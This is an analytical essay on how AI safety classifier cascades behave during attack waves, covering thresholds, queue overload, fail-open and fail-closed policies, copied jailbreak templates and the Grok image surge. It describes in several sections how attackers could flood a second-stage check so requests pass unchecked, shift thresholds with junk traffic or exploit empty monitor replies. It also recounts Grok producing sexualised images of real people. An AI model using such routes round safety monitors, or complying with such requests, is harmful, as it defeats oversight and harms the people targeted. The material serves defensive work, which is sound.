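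Correct algebra is not enough reason to accept that result. The figure of 830 comes from a day when the provider flagged 1% of traffic, and it assumes that each false positive does the same harm however many there are. Refusing 40% of harmless requests is probably much more than 40 times as bad as refusing 1%, because people stop relying on the service. The provider may also never have made the judgement that the figure implies. If it chose 1% because its reviewers could read that much, 830 reflects the size of the review team and has little to do with the harm of a miss.

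Saerens and colleagues mention that when the base rate is unknown, one can instead set the threshold for the least favourable base rate and keep it there. With a cost ratio of 830, this "min-max" threshold is about −0.2, and the provider would flag 58% of harmless requests every day, whether or not there is an attack wave.

### One base rate or many

The cost rule flags so many harmless requests partly because it applies the same 5% base rate of attacks to every request. But the attacks in a wave may be concentrated in some accounts. Suppose that, out of a million requests, 100,000 come from a group of accounts whose requests are half attacks, and the other 900,000 still have the ordinary base rate of 0.01%. The global base rate is again about 5%.

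If the provider applies the cost rule to each group separately, the threshold for the 900,000 stays at 2.33, and the threshold for the suspicious group falls to −0.74. False positives drop from about 384,000 to 47,000, and misses drop from 145 to 27. Both kinds of error fall because an account's history, like the score, is evidence about its next request, and a threshold based on a global base rate doesn't use that history.

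The most useful way to divide the traffic depends on the wave. Attack rates per account work against a few accounts that send many attacks, and rates per product work against attacks that exploit a weakness in one interface. If thousands of people paste in the same jailbreak, each account may send only one or two attacks, but the prompts form a cluster of near-identical text with a very high base rate of attacks.

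Separate thresholds also make sense because classifiers perform unevenly across subjects. The model in *Iris Content Guard* catches only 61.1% of harmful requests about chemical weapons at the threshold where it catches 78.6% of harmful requests overall. The harm from a miss also varies by subject, just as the cost of a miss varies with the size of the payment in Elkan's example. A provider could reasonably use a lower threshold for chemical weapons than for insults, even if both had the same base rate.

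The main difficulty is a shortage of data. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a paper on monitors for AI agents, notes that a limit on the overall false-alarm rate does not limit the rate in any particular group, and that a deployer may want separate limits. But the paper does not claim to control the rate in each group, because several of its groups contain too few examples to set and test a threshold. A new account with five requests also provides too little data, so the provider would have to start from the base rate of the product or cluster and adjust it as the account's record grows.

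Harmless users who fall into a suspicious group also fare badly. In the example, the provider flags 77% of their requests. There will be few such users in a group of near-identical jailbreak prompts, but there could be thousands in a group that covers everyone on a university network, so a provider should be much more reluctant to tighten its threshold for the network.

### Whether to tighten during a wave

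The reason to tighten the threshold is to catch harmful requests that would otherwise get through. In the example, a provider that leaves its threshold unchanged lets through 12,600 harmful requests per million, almost all of which it could have stopped. If some of those requests concern weapons capable of mass casualties, a day of worse service for other users may be acceptable. Anthropic accepted a similar tradeoff as a precaution when it launched Claude Fable 5 with a broad biology block.

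In *The safety penalty*, written for the security company Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that increasingly restrictive models hamper security teams as they respond to incidents in real time, while their adversaries face no such limits. This objection to tightening is especially strong during a wave of requests for help with cyberattacks, because defenders may need the model most in those same hours. The formula can account for this. If a false positive does ten times as much harm during the wave, the best threshold in the example is about 1.0 instead of 0.24, and the provider flags 16% of harmless requests instead of 40%.

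Tightening also gives attackers a new way to cause harm. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) demonstrates attacks that use a safeguard's false positives to deny service to legitimate users, either through adversarial prompts or by poisoning the fine-tuning data. A provider that tightens globally would make this easier, since the attacker would only have to send enough obviously harmful requests to raise the estimated base rate, even if the classifier blocked them all. In the example, 50,000 such requests per million cause about 375,000 additional refusals of harmless requests, or 7.5 for each harmful one sent.

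With a flag budget, an attacker can instead raise the threshold. The same 50,000 junk requests push it up to 3.85, so a real attack with a typical score of 3 passes. Attackers can't move a fixed score threshold in either direction, which is a strong argument for keeping it as the default and requiring a person to approve any large change.

Tightening thresholds by account or prompt cluster answers much of the sabotage objection, because the junk mostly raises the base rate of the groups that sent it. A provider can also limit how far any threshold may fall without human approval. The remaining harm to users depends on what happens to a flagged request. The harm is smaller if a less capable model answers the request, as now happens on most of Anthropic's interfaces, and smaller still if the flag only sends it to a second stage that can clear it. But at a threshold of 0.24, the first stage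 in the example would escalate 43% of all traffic instead of 1%, and the second stage would need enough capacity to check all of those requests.

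## What happens when the second stage runs out of capacity

The running example has so far assumed the second stage can check everything it receives. Suppose instead that it can handle 80,000 checks an hour. In the quiet hour, with 100 attacks, the first stage sends it 55,095 requests, or 69% of its capacity. Almost every additional attack adds a check, so the second stage reaches capacity at about 26,300 attacks an hour, or roughly seven a second.

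### How the queue builds up

With 50,000 attacks an hour, the first stage escalates 102,500 requests an hour. The second stage can check only 80,000 of them, so 22,500 are waiting after one hour. A request that joins the queue then will wait 22,500 ÷ 80,000 of an hour, or about 17 minutes. After two hours the wait is 34 minutes, and it keeps growing as long as the wave lasts.

Delays begin before the second stage is full, because requests don't arrive at even intervals. Several come at once, some have to wait, and a busy system has few idle moments in which to catch up. In the simplest queueing model, with one machine, random arrivals and random checking times,

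average wait = arrival rate ÷ (capacity − arrival rate) × average time per check

The term in brackets is the spare capacity. As it shrinks towards zero, the wait grows without limit.

| Attacks per hour | Escalations per hour | Capacity in use | Average wait, as a multiple of the time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55,095 | 69% | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 64,500 | 81% | 4.2 |
| 20,000 | 74,000 | 93% | 12 |
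| 25,000 | 78,750 | 98% | 63 |
| 50,000 | 102,500 | 128% | keeps growing |

The first 10,000 attacks roughly double the wait, while going from 20,000 to 25,000 multiplies it by five. A real second stage runs many checks in parallel, so waits are shorter and don't rise steeply until the stage is closer to full capacity. Bursts of traffic make the steep rise start at a lower load.

Average delay is a poor early warning of overload, and tracking the share of capacity in use gives the provider more time to react. A single machine that did 80,000 checks an hour would take 45 milliseconds for each, so waiting for 63 checks to finish would take less than three seconds. Users might hardly notice that delay, even though about 1,300 more attacks an hour would make the queue grow without limit.

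Few people will wait 17 minutes for a chatbot, and software usually times out much sooner. With a time limit of 30 seconds, the queue is too long once it holds about 670 checks. At 50,000 attacks an hour, it reaches that length in less than two minutes. If the second stage handles requests in order of arrival and doesn't discard expired ones, almost every verdict from then on comes too late to use, even though the machines are running at full capacity.

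Attackers can also make each request take more computation to process. *When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) reports that crafted inputs raised the token cost of language model cascades by up to 148.9%.

### What retries add

People whose attacks fail often try again. The cascade in the example blocks 90.25% of attacks. If 80% of blocked attackers retry, each request leads to another with a probability of 0.8 × 0.9025 = 0.722. The expected number of requests per original attack is then

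1 + 0.722 + 0.722² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.722) ≈ 3.6

The 50,000 attacks an hour become about 180,000, and escalations rise to about 226,000, almost three times what the second stage can handle.

Retries also help attackers succeed. Each attempt has a 9.75% chance of getting through, so with an average of 3.6 attempts, about 35% of the original attacks eventually succeed. This calculation treats attempts as independent. The true figure would be lower if attackers resent the same text, because the classifiers would probably give the same verdict, and higher if they learned from each refusal. The calculation also assumes that verdicts arrive on time. Once the second stage is overloaded, attackers see errors or delays instead of refusals, and nobody knows in advance how many will keep trying.

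### Why overload can outlast the wave

If the wave stops after an hour and nobody retries, the second stage still has 22,500 checks in its queue. Its spare capacity is about 25,000 checks an hour, so clearing them takes 54 minutes. After a six-hour wave, clearing the backlog takes more than five hours.

Automatic retries may keep the queue from clearing even after the attack ends. Many programs that call a language model resend a request when it times out. Suppose the attackers have left, but every escalated harmless request still times out and the user's software resends each one once. The usual 55,000 escalations become 110,000, which is more than the second stage can handle. The queue keeps growing, so requests keep timing out and the software keeps resending them.

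*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named this pattern. In a metastable failure, a temporary shock pushes a system into a bad state, and a feedback loop keeps it there after the shock has passed. The researchers drew on years of experience with large systems and noted that such failures are easy to explain afterwards but hard to predict. Brooker (2021) recommended the paper in a blog post but thought it overstated its novelty, because people in control systems and operations research already knew such problems well.

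*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) describes how a system gets into this position. In a stable state, the load is low enough that the system recovers from any temporary overload by itself. In a vulnerable state, the system handles ordinary load, but a large enough shock can tip it into metastable failure. Operators often choose the vulnerable state because it is much more efficient. For example, a database that can answer 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache answers 90% of them. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle.

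A safety cascade saves money as a cache does, by keeping most requests away from a more expensive second stage. The first stage clears 94.5% of harmless requests, so a second stage that can do 80,000 checks an hour is enough for a service with a million requests an hour. An attack wave acts like a partial cache failure, because the first stage clears only 5% of the attacks and sends the rest to the second stage.

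Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21 metastable failures, though a few could only be classed as plausible because the reports lacked detail. Retries sustained more than half of them. Incidents with a reported duration most commonly lasted four to ten hours, and one lasted more than three days. Engineers shed load, for example by throttling or dropping requests, in over 55% of cases. Companies mostly publish reports on severe outages, so short failures are probably underrepresented.

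A server can stay overloaded after a surge in traffic ends, even if its normal load is only half its capacity. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated server that could process ten requests a second and normally received five. Clients gave up after five seconds and retried up to five times. The load rose to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned to five. The server recovered when its queue was limited to 35 requests, but with a limit of 150 it had still not recovered when the simulation ended half an hour later.

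The likely reason is that 150 requests take 15 seconds to process, three times as long as the clients would wait, while 35 take only 3.5 seconds. Once a queue takes longer to clear than the time limit, the server processes requests that clients have already abandoned. With a 30-second limit, the provider in the running example should cap its queue well below 670 checks and turn away any requests beyond the cap.

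A server running closer to capacity recovers slowly unless its load is reduced. In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) simulated a server with the same capacity and a normal load of 9.5 requests a second. Its queue had still not emptied 600 seconds after a 200-second spike. It recovered quickly when the researchers throttled arrivals to eight a second, which meant turning away about one request in six. They also point out that a simple queue without retries has no metastable state, because it drains whenever arrivals are below capacity, however slowly.

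Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues argue in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) that shedding load treats a symptom. In their model of a retry storm, the server wastes effort on retries of requests it has already answered, which delays new requests and causes more retries. Two changes eliminated the failure: exponential backoff, in which a client waits longer before each successive retry, and serving original requests before retries. The researchers prefer the second because it avoids the delay that backoff adds. Limiting the number of retries does not rule out the failure.

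Serving original requests first also helps in a safety cascade because attackers who resend a blocked request go to the back of the queue. But they can reword the request so that it looks new, and they have no reason to follow a backoff rule. The two fixes therefore work mainly with legitimate users' software. To slow down attackers, a provider needs limits it can enforce itself, such as a per-minute cap on how many of an account's requests go to the second stage.

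None of these studies models a safety classifier, so the evidence that a cascade could fail this way is indirect. But the conditions for this failure are common: a time limit, automatic retries, and a queue in which requests can wait longer than the time limit. A provider can easily check whether its own second stage meets them.

### What to do when a check does not return

When the time limit passes, the system can let the request through (fail open) or block it (fail closed). It can also hold the request until a verdict arrives, or pass it to a weaker model.

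With 50,000 attacks an hour and no retries, 22,500 requests an hour go unchecked. If they are a random sample of the escalated requests, about 12,100 are harmless and 10,400 are attacks. A provider that fails open misses about 14,800 attacks an hour instead of 4,900. If it fails closed, it wrongly blocks about 12,500 harmless requests an hour instead of 500. (These figures assume that the second stage discards expired requests and so does 80,000 useful checks an hour.)

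Failing open is easiest to justify when the capacity shortage has nothing to do with attackers, such as when a faulty update or a network problem causes it. In the quiet hour, only about one in 580 escalated requests is harmful. Blocking them all would make sense only if a miss were at least 580 times as bad as a false block.

Microsoft's *Content filtering*, a documentation page for the Azure OpenAI service, describes a system that fails open. If the filter is down or too slow, "your request will still complete without content filtering". The response has the usual status code for success but includes an error message showing that the filter didn't run. A later version of the page, for Azure AI Foundry, has the same rule.

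The core categories of this filter are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. For most such content, failing open is easier to defend than for help with a biological weapon. But an application whose developer never checks for the error message will show unfiltered answers as if they had been filtered. An attacker who calls the service directly can also read the message and learn when the filter is off. Microsoft separately monitors the service for abuse, which may catch some of these cases later.

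During an attack wave of 50,000 attacks an hour, 46% of escalated requests are harmful, so blocking an unchecked one makes sense even if a miss is only about 1.2 times as bad as a false block. A policy chosen for ordinary outages can therefore be badly wrong when attackers cause the overload. Failing open also gives attackers a reason to cause an overload. In the example, seven junk requests a second fill the second stage, and the attackers' harmful requests can then get through without its check.

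Failing closed, which means blocking any request the second stage can't check, removes the incentive to flood that stage with junk requests to get harmful ones through. It suits categories in which a single miss could be catastrophic, but it lets attackers use the same flood to deny service to legitimate users. Most users would notice nothing because their requests never go to the second stage. A biologist or security engineer, whose ordinary questions often do, could lose access for hours.

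Holding a request avoids both kinds of error but delays the answer. This works for batch jobs, agents that run overnight, and brief overloads in a chat. OpenAI's mid-stream pauses already hold some answers this way. Holding every request for 17 minutes would have the same effect as failing closed, because users would leave.

The provider can also answer immediately and run the check later, when there is spare capacity. A late check can't recall a harmful answer, but it lets the provider identify the account that received it and count how many harmful answers it missed. Any system that fails open should do this.

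The remaining option is to let a weaker model answer. Anthropic already does this with blocked requests on most of its interfaces, and could do the same with requests whose check has timed out. Legitimate users would still get an answer, though a worse one, and attackers would get a model less able to help with weapons or hacking. This works only if the weaker model can't cause serious harm even when jailbroken, since its own safeguards may be easier to get around. The weaker model also needs enough capacity to handle 22,500 requests an hour in this example, or about 146,000 with retries.

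For the most dangerous subjects, the weaker model seems to me the wrong thing to give up last.

 When capacity is short everywhere, it is safer to refuse such requests outright and to fail open only on milder subjects.

### Reasoning models that return an empty reply

A check can also fail without timing out. Some second stages are reasoning models, which write hidden reasoning before giving a verdict. Providers pay for that reasoning by the token, so they may cap its length, and an overloaded team has an incentive to lower the cap. Leong (2026) found in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that a model can use its whole token allowance on reasoning and return an empty reply.

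Leong asked three reasoning models, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate the risk of 100 prompts from 0 to 1. With a cap of 16 tokens, none returned a valid score. With a cap of 500, each returned valid scores for 99 or 100 of the prompts and separated harmful from harmless ones almost perfectly.

Leong discovered the problem by accident. In an earlier test, 12 of 31 models seemed to rate every prompt as dangerous because many of the replies were empty, and the program that read them had filled in a default score of 1.0, meaning unsafe. Leong had first suspected a side effect of the models' training. With a default of 0, the program would have let every such request through, and neither default produces an error message.

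For o3, Leong measured how the share of valid scores depends on the cap, and fitted the curve

share of valid scores = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (cap − T₅₀)))

Here T₅₀ is the token cap at which half the replies contain a score, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. T₅₀ was 46 tokens for simple harmless prompts and 117 for harmful prompts with an adversarial suffix, a string of characters meant to confuse a classifier. To give valid scores 90% of the time, o3 needed about 59 tokens for the harmless prompts and about 164 for the harmful ones.

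A team that uses ordinary traffic to test a lower token cap could miss a large drop in detection. At 80 tokens, the fitted curves predict a valid score for more than 99% of harmless prompts but only about 15% of adversarial ones. If the running example's second stage behaved like this and the system treated empty replies as safe, the cascade's detection rate would fall from 90% to about 14%.

Leong used one scoring prompt and small samples, and the adversarial prompts differed from the harmless ones in length and content as well as harmfulness, so the exact thresholds won't carry over to other models. Raising the token cap doesn't always help. In a retest with a cap of at least 200 tokens, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini returned no valid score for any of ten adversarial prompts. Leong recommends treating an empty reply as a failed check. The provider can then count these failures and handle them like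 timeouts.

### Fitting the load to the capacity

The simplest remedy is to keep spare capacity. Enough machines for 226,000 checks an hour would handle the example's wave, including retries, and would still use less than a quarter of the compute needed to check every request. But they would be idle most of the time, and a wave of 250,000 attacks would overwhelm them even without retries. A provider can instead reassign machines from less urgent work, but it must do so quickly, because in the example the queue passes the 30-second limit in under two minutes.

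Load shedding works immediately, but how many harmless requests it refuses depends on which requests the provider sheds. To bring escalations down from 102,500 to 80,000 by turning away requests at random before they enter the cascade, the provider would have to refuse 22% of all traffic, including about 220,000 harmless requests an hour. If it instead refused only escalated requests at random, it would turn away about 12,100 harmless ones an hour.

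The provider can do much better by using the first stage's scores, which it already has. Suppose these scores follow normal distributions, as in the example with different threshold rules. If the first stage escalates 95% of attacks and 5.5% of harmless requests, the mean scores of the two groups are about 3.24 standard deviations apart. The table compares four ways to handle the 22,500 requests an hour that the second stage can't check, assuming the second stage catches 95% of the attacks it does check, whatever their first-stage score.

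| Treatment of the 22,500 unchecked requests | Missed attacks per hour | Harmless requests blocked per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Let a random selection through | 14,800 | 400 |
| Block a random selection | 4,400 | 12,500 |
| Let the lowest-scoring ones through | 6,200 | up to 500 |
| Block the highest-scoring ones | 3,800 | up to 850 |

A risk-ordered queue checks the highest-scoring requests first and lets the rest through unchecked when capacity runs out. Only about 1,400 of the 22,500 unchecked requests are attacks, compared with 10,400 if the unchecked requests were chosen at random. The advantage shrinks as the wave grows. With 250,000 attacks an hour, the first stage escalates 237,500 of them, and at least 157,500 go unchecked however well the provider orders the queue. The same limit makes a flag budget fail.

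A provider that fails closed should use the opposite order, checking the less suspicious requests, which may well be harmless, and blocking the most suspicious ones without a check. To relieve the second stage, this uses the upper threshold from the Gemini cascade that Kramár and colleagues describe. In the example, only about 350 of the 22,500 highest-scoring requests are harmless, so this treatment adds few false blocks and has fewer misses than any of the others.

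The first stage can relieve the second further by blocking some requests directly. If it blocks 80% of attacks and escalates another 15%, escalations fall from 102,500 to 62,500 an hour, well within capacity. But it also blocks harmless requests that score as high as those attacks. With the normal distributions above, a threshold that blocks 80% of attacks also blocks 0.8% of harmless requests, or about 8,200 an hour. The provider can block fewer requests and still get through this wave, since directly blocking about 44% of attacks brings the load down to 80,000 an hour, and a slightly lower threshold leaves some margin.

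Retries cause the first stage to block more harmless requests. If 80% of blocked attackers try again, the first stage has to block about 79% of attacks directly to keep escalations within the second stage's capacity, and it wrongly blocks about 7,400 harmless requests an hour as a result. At that point, slowing down repeat attempts helps more than adjusting the threshold again.

Real scores also don't fit normal distributions neatly, and some harmless requests look very much like attacks. At the single threshold Kramár and colleagues chose, their main probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts but 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions that resembled attacks. An upper threshold would be higher and flag fewer of both, but security professionals would probably still get most of the false blocks. The provider can limit the damage by switching on direct blocking only when the second stage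 is nearly full and sending the blocked requests to a weaker model.

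## Copied jailbreaks and coordinated accounts

So far, the attacks in the running example have been a varied mix, and the cascade catches 90.25% of them at any volume. But real attackers copy each other's jailbreaks once they find one that works, so thousands of requests can arrive with mostly the same text. The harmful requests then differ from the earlier ones, so this is no longer a pure prior shift, and the 90.25% detection rate no longer applies.

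If all 50,000 attacks in an hour are copies of one jailbreak that the cascade catches 20% of the time, the cascade misses 40,000 of them, compared with 4,875 for the varied mix.

### Errors that all the copies share

Many of the jailbreaks people share are templates. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) divides such a prompt into a reusable part, meant to defeat the safeguards, and a slot for the user's request. Copies differ only in the request, so a classifier that the template fools will tend to miss most of them.

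For n attacks, each with a probability m of getting through, the number of misses has a variance of

n × m × (1 − m) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two attacks. With 50,000 unrelated attacks, ρ is zero and the standard deviation is 66, so almost every such hour has between 4,700 and 5,100 misses. If ρ is only 0.1, the standard deviation is about 4,700, nearly as large as the average itself.

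People also pass on the prompts that worked, so copied prompts are not a random sample of attacks. If one attack in 1,000 on an ordinary day used the template from the example, it would lower the average detection rate by 0.07 percentage points. Hardly any evaluation would detect that drop, yet the same template can make up a whole wave of attacks. Anthropic reported that its 2025 classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but a public bounty programme still found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that works across many forbidden questions.

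The signs operators see depend on which stage the template gets past. If it gets past the first stage, only about 10,500 of the 50,000 copies go to the second, and total escalations are about 65,500 an hour, within the second stage's capacity of 80,000. The varied wave did much less harm but overloaded the second stage. If the template gets past the second stage instead, escalations rise to 102,500 an hour and blocks stay low.

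### What one discovery in 198,000 attempts means

The red-team results for Anthropic's probe cascade measure how hard it is to find such a template. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that participants spent 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts, with bounties of up to $35,000. The one serious vulnerability participants found took 30 hours to develop. Nobody found an attack that got the model to answer all eight forbidden questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

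One vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts is weak evidence about the underlying rate. The usual 95% interval runs from about one in 36,000 attempts to one in 8 million. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Attempts by the same person also build on each other, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Even if the rate is exact, it measures how often people discover attacks, which has little to do with how often an attack works once discovered. At one discovery per 1,736 hours, an attacker who works alone for 40 hours has about a 2% chance of discovering one. A thousand such attackers can expect about 23 discoveries, and they need only one if they share it. In the running example, 50,000 varied attempts an hour would yield a discovery every four hours at the red-team rate. It would probably take longer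 in practice, because most attackers are less skilled than people who compete for bounties.

A low discovery rate still helps, because it stops most people who work alone and gives the provider more time to find the flaw first. A successful jailbreak may also make the model worse at its task. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions using two attacks of the kind that had beaten the 2025 design. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The spread between attacks matters more than the average here too, since people will presumably share the one that reduces accuracy less.

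The bounty results also depend on who takes part. No bounty participant had found a universal jailbreak for the earlier two-stage cascade, but expert red-teamers working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The team also found that ordinary infrastructure bugs outside the classifiers can work as jailbreaks, and such a bug would make the safeguards fail in the same way for every user.

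### How jailbreaks spread

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study of how jailbreaks are shared, though it is now dated. It collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had posted on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. About 800 accounts had posted them, and 79% of those accounts did so only once. Another 28 kept refining and posting prompts for more than 100 days.

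Shen and colleagues grouped prompts with similar wording into 131 families. More than 90% of the families were small. On average, two accounts shared a small family on two sources for 42 days before it disappeared. The 11 largest families averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days. Prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later, so a provider that watched Reddit and Discord could often have had a few weeks' notice. But one family took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites, apparently because its users had asked each other to keep it off public platforms.

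These are counts of posts, and nobody outside the AI companies knows how many people used each prompt. Piet and colleagues estimated use from 2023 votes on a jailbreak-sharing website. They assumed that half of users pick prompts in proportion to total votes and the other half pick whichever prompts are gaining votes fastest. In their simulation, a few prompts dominated the daily attacks, one after another.

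*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey of chatbot users, found 168 men and 60 women who had tried a jailbreak, roughly a quarter of the sample of about 900 that its percentages imply. Many wanted to test the limits or to be entertained, and others wanted information that the chatbot had refused them. The newest and the longest-standing users tried most often. A jailbreak that becomes famous therefore has a large audience, and although much of it is only curious, the classifiers still have to handle its requests.

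Stevens's *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, written for a security vendor, describes the jailbreak trade from July 2025 to July 2026. Early prompts were mostly copied, unverified and often useless, and the activity has since moved beyond them. Antipov's (2026) *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник*, published on a Russian security news site in July 2026, reported that a hacker had turned a Claude jailbreak into a commercial service and that cybercriminals were testing and spreading the method. A service like this could make many customers' errors even more alike, because all their requests would go through the same jailbreak. Its operator would also have a financial reason to replace the jailbreak as soon as it stopped working.

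### The Grok surge of January 2026

The best-documented surge in misuse did not require a jailbreak. In late December 2025, X began letting users have its chatbot, Grok, alter photos of real people. Interest surged on 31 December, when the company's owner, Elon Musk, shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

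They estimated that at least 41% of the new images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and used a broader definition that included men and children. It put the share at 65%, or about three million. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which the group extrapolated to more than 23,000. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) published an independent researcher's one-day count of about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. That is close to the first estimate, since 1.8 million images in nine days is about 8,300 an hour.

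None of these sources gives the sexualised share before the surge, so the change in the base rate is unknown. But even if all 311,762 earlier images had been sexualised, the number of sexualised images would have risen almost sixfold. The surge was much more severe than the worst hour in the running example, which has a base rate of 20%.

Grok mostly complied, so the case shows how fast demand can grow but not how well a cascade would have held up. The requests spread like a copied jailbreak because Grok answered in public, and each picture showed other users what to ask for. X limited image generation to paying users on 8 January, which greatly reduced the number of images. The Independent dates the technical restrictions on undressing people to 14 January, two weeks after the surge began. According to Conger and colleagues, Grok's public account then largely ignored requests for bikinis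 but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and the restrictions didn't cover Grok's own app and website.

### Campaigns that spread across thousands of accounts

Some waves have a single organiser. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation that Anthropic's terms forbid. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

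The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a person sending 20 messages a day would reach in about five weeks. The campaigns bought access from resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network operated more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the campaign's requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

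The content of a single request provided almost no evidence of abuse. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks the model to act as a careful data analyst, which thousands of honest customers might write. A safety cascade would correctly let it through. The campaigns stood out because hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt, all directed at one narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns. Anthropic linked the campaigns to the three companies through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same actors.

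Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the announcement to argue for export controls. It published too little data for outsiders to check the attribution. The detection method is still plausible, and it works for a simple arithmetic reason.

Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a campaign, and a shared payment method is 30 times as common among campaign accounts as among others. An account with a shared payment method then has only a 0.3% chance of belonging to the campaign. If it also shows synchronised timing and near-identical prompts, each also 30 times as common among campaign accounts, the chance rises to 73%. That figure is correct only if the three signals are independent, and they often aren't, because a company that runs the same script from many employees' accounts will show all three.

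Classifier scores from identical copies don't add up as evidence. If a jailbreak gets a misleadingly low score, 50,000 copies only repeat the error. The number of copies, however, is new information. If a text normally appears ten times an hour, it will rarely exceed 20 by chance, and a wave of 50,000 copies an hour reaches that number in about two seconds. A high count reveals copying, which may be harmless (a popular recipe prompt could also produce one), so a person or a stronger model still has to read one copy, but can then apply the same judgment to all of them.

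### Learning to block a jailbreak from a few examples

Shared errors also help the defender, since one fix can stop every copy. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a provider can learn from a single example in *Rapid Response*. For each of six types of attack, they gave a language model one successful example and had it write 1,000 imitations with different harmful requests. They then fine-tuned an input classifier on the imitations and on harmless prompts.

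Averaged over three language models, the fine-tuned classifier reduced the success rate of new attacks of the same types by 99.6%, and of variants the defence had not seen by 93.6%. Much of this reduction came from the imitations. Across both test sets, 12% of attacks succeeded when the classifier was fine-tuned only on repeated copies of the original examples, compared with about 1.3% when it was fine-tuned on the full set.

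These factors may not hold in a real wave, but they allow a rough comparison of quality and speed. The table shows the total number of misses if the 50,000 copies an hour continue for 24 hours.

| Time until the fix is live | Misses if the fix cuts them 240-fold | Misses if it cuts them 15-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 44,000 | 101,000 |
| 4 hours | 163,000 | 213,000 |
| 6 hours | 243,000 | 288,000 |
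| No fix | 960,000 | 960,000 |

A 15-fold fix after four hours prevents more harm than a 240-fold fix after six, and even a fix within an hour comes after 40,000 misses. A provider should therefore release a rough filter first and improve it later, as long as the rough one doesn't block too many harmless requests. Peng and colleagues don't report how long a real deployment would take. They assume that someone can identify successful jailbreaks after the fact, and warn that rapid response may not be enough where one harmful answer can do great damage.

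Piet and colleagues tested a slower, automatic form of learning on data from 2023. A classifier trained on one month of attacks and then not updated missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own labels cut the overall miss rate from about 4% to 0.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which was as good as weekly retraining on human labels.

But this method depends on jailbreaks changing gradually, and the researchers expect it to fail on a completely new kind. In the running example, the cascade labels 40,000 of the 50,000 copies harmless, so retraining on those labels would teach it to treat the jailbreak as harmless.

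To detect the first example of a new jailbreak, the same team built a second monitor that checks only requests that drew a harmful answer. It separates the template from the request, combines the template with ten other forbidden requests, and raises an alarm if the answers cover at least five kinds of harm. This monitor missed 4.1% of attacks at a false-positive rate of about 1%, and caught some unfamiliar attacks that the retrained classifier had missed. The researchers consider it too prone to false alarms for automatic retraining, and suggest using it to flag possible new threats for analysts. The monitor has many chances to detect a popular jailbreak, but it can miss every use if the harmful answers are well disguised.

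### What the fixes cost harmless users

Peng and colleagues set the fine-tuned classifier's threshold so that its refusal rate would match the original's, and refusals on real ChatGPT conversations rose only slightly. But those conversations had been filtered to remove inappropriate content, so they included few of the harmless requests that most resemble a jailbreak.

Nearly all of the additional false blocks can fall on harmless requests that resemble the jailbreak. Suppose that 2,000 of the million harmless requests an hour look like the new jailbreak, and the fix blocks 30% of them. False blocks more than double, from 500 to 1,100 an hour, but the overall false-positive rate rises by only 0.06 percentage points. To detect the increase reliably, a provider has to test the fix on these lookalikes.

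Sometimes adversarial prompts look exactly like legitimate ones. In June 2026, a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 caused a dispute over cybersecurity. On his blog, the software developer Willison (2026) quoted a commenter who argued that the prompts had worked "because they were defensive requests", and that removing the ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs. If so, retraining cannot separate attackers from legitimate users by their text, and the provider has to consider who is asking.

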